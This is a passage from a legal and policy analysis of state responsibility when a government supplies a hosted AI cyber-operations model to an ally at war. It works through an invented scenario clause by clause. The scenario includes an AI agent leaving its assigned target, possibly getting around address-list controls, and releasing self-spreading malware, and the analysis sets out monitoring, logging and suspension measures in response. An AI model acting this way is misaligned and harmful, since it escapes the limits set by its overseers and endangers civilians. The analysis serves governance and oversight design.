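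| Due diligence from Day 41 | The government ignored the victim's complaint while the servers were still sending commands | 12 million | Only the later losses |

The basic facts do not support a claim of joint operation, and a claim of assistance would probably fail for lack of knowledge. The realistic claim against the supplying state is therefore due diligence, if the malware came from the company's servers.

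The amount of the claim then depends on when the government learned of the malware. If the company warned it on Day 38, blocking the release could have prevented the entire loss. The government would reply that the ally could have released the malware from its own machines, which is a good argument if the ally had a copy. If the government first learned of the malware from the complaint on Day 41, it could have saved only the modems that failed later. If 1,000 of the 4,000 modems failed after a diligent government would have cut off the commands, the claim would be 3 million euros, at 3,000 euros per modem.

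The uninvolved state should claim the full 12 million from the ally, because that claim needs no evidence about the supplier. But the ally is fighting an invasion and may not be able to pay, so the claim against the supplying state may be worth more. On Day 41 the uninvolved state should send the host state its technical evidence, ask it to stop the commands and to have the company preserve its logs, and reserve its right to compensation.

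The loss is far too small to justify self-defence. The uninvolved state would also find it hard to plead necessity unless the modems served something like an ambulance network and the host state refused to act. If the ally refuses to pay, the uninvolved state could suspend trade benefits worth roughly 12 million euros after giving notice and offering to negotiate. Because the malware violated only the uninvolved state's own sovereignty, a friendly government could take countermeasures on its behalf only under the view, supported by Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica, that international law allows states to do so for an injured state.

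The enemy can also claim reparation for the deliberate blackout on Day 33. Its claim against the supplying state depends mainly on messages and incident reports that neither the company nor the two governments will want to release.

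## Writing the terms on which a model is supplied

The terms that the supplier and its ally agree before access begins largely determine whether those messages and incident reports exist. The terms can set a deadline for reporting accidents, name the people who may ask an engineer to remove a safeguard, and require the company to keep logs. If a government leaves these points open, it will have to settle them during a war, probably just after something has gone wrong.

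Closer supervision can either reduce or increase the supplier's legal risk. Officials who read the ally's plans may learn of an unlawful attack in time to stop helping with it. If they keep helping, their state has the knowledge that responsibility for assistance requires. If they approve targets, their state gains a role in the operations and may become a party to the war. Deliberate ignorance is no safer, because a court may treat it as knowledge. The supplier's most defensible position is to learn a good deal about how the ally uses the model, act on what it learns, and leave the choice of targets to the ally.

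### Assessing the recipient and the war

Moynihan advises governments to establish the facts, identify the risks and look for ways to reduce them before deciding whether to help. She would ask which agency will receive the help, how it interprets its legal obligations, whether the state has kept earlier promises and whether it investigates its own violations. Where lives are at stake, she would also ask how the recipient selects targets and estimates harm to civilians. The supplier of an AI model also needs to know who watches an agent while it runs and how quickly that person can stop it.

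The United Nations makes a similar assessment before it supports forces other than its own. Under its human rights due diligence policy, the UN body concerned weighs the risks and benefits of the support, taking into account the recipient's record of complying with international law and of holding offenders to account. According to Moynihan, the policy demands more of the UN than the ILC's articles on international organisations do.

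Britain's nearest equivalent is the UK government's *Overseas Security and Justice Assistance (OSJA) Human Rights Guidance* (2017), whose foreword accepts that Britain will work with some countries whose human rights records concern it. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Security and Justice Assistance Guidance* (2014) explains that officials must also assess any export-controlled equipment included in the help against the export criteria. A supply that combines a model with engineers might need both assessments, since the engineers provide training and the model may be a controlled export. Reprieve (2024), a human rights group, reported a warning from a coalition of NGOs that the government's review of this guidance risked "rubber stamping" a flawed policy. A government can more easily show that its procedure is real if it can point to requests it refused or restricted.

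The assessment must also cover who attacked whom in the war, what the ally asked for and whether it is occupying anyone else's territory. It is easiest to decide at this stage that the war rules out military help.

A written assessment lowers the risk of responsibility for assistance and supports a plea of collective self-defence. Germany's licensing reviews helped it in this way when Nicaragua sought urgent measures. But the assessment can also become evidence against the supplier. If it predicts attacks on civilians and a minister approves access without conditions, the claimant will have much of the evidence it needs. Leaving the prediction out would not help much, because what officials know counts as the state's knowledge even if they don't write it down.

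### Choosing between control and independence

Hosted access exposes the supplier for longer than a weights transfer does, but it also lets the supplier enforce its terms. A government should transfer weights only to an ally that it would trust to use the model without any technical limits.

The ally may see the same choice differently. In July 2026 Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at Ukraine's digital ministry, said that Ukraine would favour AI systems it could run on its own servers and limit those that stay under a provider's control, including the main models of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that the American order restricting Anthropic's models had reinforced this policy. Kyslyi called AI sovereignty "a necessity" but did not object to foreign models that Ukraine could run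 itself.

Ukraine has continued to use hosted models. The assistant in its government app used Google's Gemini, which Kyslyi called an interim solution. Ukraine removed personal data from queries before sending them. It was also developing its own model with the mobile operator Kyivstar, based on Google's open Gemma, for government, business and the military.

Suppliers should expect other allies at war to reason the same way. The switch that lets a supplier stop an unlawful attack also lets it cut off a lawful defence, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the ally's conduct. An ally is more likely to accept hosted access if the agreement lists narrow grounds for suspension, promises notice where that is safe and keeps defensive services running. One compromise is to install the model on the ally's machines with a key that the supplier renews each month. The supplier could still shut the model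 off by not renewing the key, so this might not satisfy Ukraine.

Export controls also treat the two forms of supply differently. The American order of June 2026 treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft controls of October 2026 list 23 AI technologies and cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could apparently give a foreign army access to a restricted model hosted in China without the licence it would need to install the model abroad, though China would still have its duties as the host state.

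Licensing lets governments assess risks and share information about approvals and refusals, according to *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. But even a good licensing system has limits, because controls on hacking tools are complicated to set up and enforce, and officials have had little guidance.

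### Limiting users, targets and uses

A clause that permits "any lawful use" gives a supplier little protection because it lets the ally decide the disputed questions. According to UK Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026), the British government told Parliament in October 2026 that states must ensure their use of offensive cyber abilities is necessary, proportionate and in line with international law. An ally could sincerely accept that standard and still believe that encrypting a bank's records is not an attack. The agreement should therefore name the effects it forbids, such as cutting civilian power, disrupting hospitals, or releasing self-spreading malware with no geographical limit.

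*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which the UK government published as part of a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools, offers useful language. Under the Code, states should license exports only to a specific end-user and for a defined lawful purpose. They should also record how they authorise their own use of such tools, and have an independent body review it. For an ally, the export rule would mean a licence for the cyber command alone, to resist the invasion, with no right to pass access to militias or volunteers. Moynihan similarly suggests working only with the parts of a state that the supplier trusts.

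The Pall Mall code is voluntary. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries had signed it, that it has no mechanism for holding them to account, and that the process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves. A state that supplied an offensive model it had built itself would therefore fall outside the process, although the same terms would make sense for that model.

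A supplier can limit use through general rules or by approving each operation. Italy chose approval for American armed drones at a base in Sicily. According to 2016 reports that Moynihan cites, it would authorise departures case by case, and only for missions to protect personnel on the ground. Case-by-case approval gives the territorial state a good chance of stopping an unlawful strike, but its officials then know about each mission and consent to it. For a state that is trying to stay out of a war, a ban on whole categories of target is safer.

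The limits should hold even if the model disobeys its instructions. Software outside the agent's control can restrict which addresses the agent reaches, and the ally can maintain the list of permitted addresses so that the company does not have to review targets. Because the ally could add a power station to its own list, the company should separately block commands to power-grid equipment. Both measures are incomplete because an attacker can split a forbidden task into steps that look harmless.

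### What the developer can insist on

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

A developer can therefore keep a term if it is willing to lose the customer, and it can enforce the term technically while the model runs on its own servers. But a government customer may turn to a competitor that attaches fewer conditions. When the customer is a foreign ally, the developer's own government can strengthen the limits by writing them into the licence. If officials instead press the company to drop a limit so that the ally can fight more effectively, the state has itself contributed to whatever follows.

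A company also needs legal protection at home. Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry discuss this in a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026). The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, published the collection with funding from Britain's National Cyber Force. Hüsch and Coventry think the most suitable way for Britain to use private firms in offensive operations is a warrant from a minister, followed by a contract that sets out the tasks. The warrant protects the firm and its staff from liability under British law, but not from prosecution in the target's courts or for international crimes.

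The protection is less certain when a British firm sells to an ally. Hüsch and Coventry think Britain would be unlikely to issue a warrant when the customer is a foreign government. The ally could issue its own warrant, but the firm might still be liable under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law, which can apply to acts abroad and covers supplying tools for hacking. A cautious firm will therefore ask the British government for written approval, which makes it harder for the government to present the supply as a private sale.

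Hüsch and Coventry warn that a contract with clear tasks and instructions is more likely to make the company's conduct attributable to the state. But a vague contract leaves the state with little control over what the company does. A supplying state can avoid much of this problem if its contract or licence sets out what the company must block, record and report, and leaves out the operations the company is to support. Hüsch and Coventry also suggest that the company might indemnify the state if the company exceeds its instructions and makes the state liable. An indemnity shifts the cost, but the injured state can still bring its claim against the supplying state.

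### Obtaining assurances that mean something

The two governments need their own agreement, even a short one, because the ally's contract with the company is not a promise to the supplying state. In it, the ally explains how it interprets the disputed rules, accepts the limits and promises to investigate violations. Moynihan calls the wider effort to understand a partner's view of the law "legal diplomacy". Through it, the supplying state would learn, for example, whether the ally considers a nine-hour blackout an attack.

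In the El Masri case, the European Court of Human Rights noted that Macedonia had sought no assurances from the United States about a detainee's treatment before he was ill-treated. In another case, it held that such assurances are not enough by themselves and that a state must examine whether they will work in practice. These rulings do not apply to the supply of weapons or models, but their reasoning carries over well. A promise from an ally that investigates its own officers deserves more weight than the same promise from one that never has.

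A state that supplies a model should not copy every condition that the Security Council set for the UN peacekeeping mission's support to the army of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2009 the Council made that support depend on the army's compliance with humanitarian, human rights and refugee law. It also required effective joint planning of the operations. Joint planning gives the helper a chance to prevent abuses, but it would be strong evidence that a state outside a war had become a party to it.

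An ally's assurances make it harder to prove that the supplier expected an unlawful attack, but only until the ally breaks them. A supplier that continues on the same terms after a serious breach shows that the conditions were not real, and by then it also knows more about the ally's conduct.

### Logging and reviewing use

In 1994 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised on whether American officials could be criminally liable for giving intelligence to foreign governments that shot down civil aircraft. It recommended making agreements under which American personnel would learn in detail how the recipients used the help, and ending the help after a material breach. The office's lawyers evidently thought that officials were safer with this knowledge, provided that they could act on it. Moynihan recommends the same measures for state responsibility.

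Germany's government said it had "no reliable information" about what happened at the American base at Ramstein, and NATO's agreement on visiting forces does not require the visiting state to provide any. This protects Germany from some claims that it knew what happened there. But critics have long pointed to the base's role in American drone strikes, so each new public report makes it harder for Germany to plead ignorance.

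The supplying state's risk of responsibility depends partly on when its officials review the ally's use of the model and what they see. Officials who read live logs see targets before an attack and may begin to comment on them, while those who review only completed operations learn about the ally's habits without taking part in its decisions. Automatic blocks and alarms can operate in real time, and company staff can examine the records when an alarm goes off. The remaining logs can stay sealed unless an incident occurs or an independent reviewer asks for them, which also meets part of the ally's need for secrecy.

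This arrangement lowers the risk of breaching due diligence and Common Article 1. It raises the risk of responsibility for assistance, but mainly if the government fails to respond. Moynihan therefore recommends that officials know whom to tell about concerns and have a procedure for taking them to ministers. After a serious report, they should find out whether it describes a single incident or a pattern. An agreement should set a deadline for this, because the service continues while they investigate.

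### Suspension and withdrawal

In November 2026, fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, adopted guidelines for companies that sell hacking tools. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers and halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties, so pressure to comply will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory technical kill switches (Starks 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

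Access to hosted models can already be cut off, so the agreement only has to specify who does this and when. Credible risk is a sensible trigger because it comes well before the near certainty that Article 16 requires. Suspension can be gradual. The company might first block one type of target, then stop agents from acting without human approval, and close the account only if the problem continues. Events in the war should also be triggers, such as the ally annexing territory or the Security Council ordering a ceasefire.

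Automatic triggers spare officials from deciding in the middle of a crisis whether to suspend access, but someone must still decide when to restore it. That is the riskiest decision in the arrangement, because the government would be giving new help after receiving a report of an incident. Officials should record what the ally changed and restore only the functions they have reason to trust. They should also avoid trading access for particular attacks, because doing so could make their state a party to the war.

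Withdrawing a model needs as much planning as supplying it. If the company closes the account midway through an agent's operation, malware may keep running in a network with nobody controlling it. The ally therefore needs a way to stop its operations without the model. The engineers should leave by the time access ends, and the company should preserve its records. A fixed expiry date also helps. British warrants of the kind Hüsch and Coventry describe typically need renewal within six months. A similar period would make the supplier repeat its assessment, although each renewal would count as fresh aid.

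### The invented agreement, clause by clause

Suppose the agreement in the example originally had two terms: the ally would use the model lawfully, and either side could end access at any time. The table gives a stricter version.

| Clause | New term | Responsibility it lowers | Responsibility it may raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and user | Only the ally's cyber command may use the model, and only to resist the invasion | Unlawful use of force, assistance | Little, though the supply is openly military |
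| Reach | The ally lists the addresses each agent may contact, and separate software enforces the list | Assistance, due diligence | Party status, if the supplying state starts approving the list |
| Forbidden effects | The company blocks attacks on power grids and hospitals, and refuses to write self-spreading malware without a geographical limit | Assistance, due diligence, Common Article 1 | Little, since the rule is general |
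| Engineers | They maintain the model and train users, and do not work on live operations | Party status, attribution | Little, but the engineers see less |
| Safeguards | Only the company's headquarters may change one, after a written request that it reports to the government | Assistance, attribution | Assistance, if the government sees the request and does nothing |
| Incidents | The ally and the company report within 24 hours, and agents stop acting unsupervised until the ally explains the cause | Due diligence, Common Article 1 | Assistance, because the government knows sooner |
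| Records | The company keeps all logs for five years and seals those it has no reason to read | Due diligence | Any claim that the logs would prove |
| Suspension | An attempt to cause a forbidden effect closes the account, and only a minister may approve reopening it | Assistance | Assistance, if the minister reopens it without good reason |

The Day 10 attack on the air defences' logistics system would have gone ahead unchanged, because it fits the purpose clause and the supplying state would not have needed to know about it beforehand.

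On Day 18 the software would probably have stopped the agent when it tried to leave its assigned target. If the agent had found a way around the address list, the block on power grids might still have prevented the blackout. If both had failed, the ally could at least have shown that it took precautions, and the supplying state could have shown that it had required them.

If both had failed, the government would have received the report on Day 19 instead of Day 20, which matters little. More importantly, agents could no longer have acted unsupervised. If the ally had explained the fault within a week, a minister might have restored their ability to do so on Day 26, after the company had repaired the block.

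The repaired block would then have stopped the ally's attempt to cut the power again on Day 33, and the attempt would have triggered the closure of its account. The ally might still have caused the blackout with its own hackers or an open-weight model, but a claim of assistance over that attack would be weak because the supplier's hosted model would not have helped. On the broad reading of Common Article 1, the supplying state would still have had to press the ally to stop. If the ally had disguised its commands well enough to deceive the company, the supplying state would have a good answer to a claim of assistance, because it had taken real measures and did not know of the plan.

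The result for Day 40 depends on whether the model or the ally's own programmers wrote the malware. Closing the account on Day 33 would have prevented the model from releasing anything from the company's servers on Day 40. The ban on self-spreading code without a geographical limit should also have stopped it from writing the malware earlier. If the ally's programmers wrote and released the malware, no clause would have protected the 4,000 modems, but the uninvolved state would have no real claim against the supplier.

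These terms put a country under invasion at a disadvantage. In this version the ally loses unsupervised agents for a week and the whole service from Day 33, 12 days before access originally ended. It could reasonably object that the company's filter might misclassify a military power supply as civilian and close the account over a lawful attack. The agreement should therefore provide a quick appeal and allow the company to correct a false alarm without a minister's approval. A complaint that the filter blocked an attack on a lawful target is harder to handle, because answering it means discussing that target. The supplying state can avoid this by refusing all exceptions for power grids, but that would forbid some lawful attacks.

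If the ally insisted on running the model itself, the agreement would keep the purpose clause, the ban on certain effects and the duty to report, but only as promises. The company could not block anything and would have no logs of the attacks. The supplying state would have to rely mainly on its assessment before Day 1, and it should refuse to send updates or engineers if the ally broke these promises.
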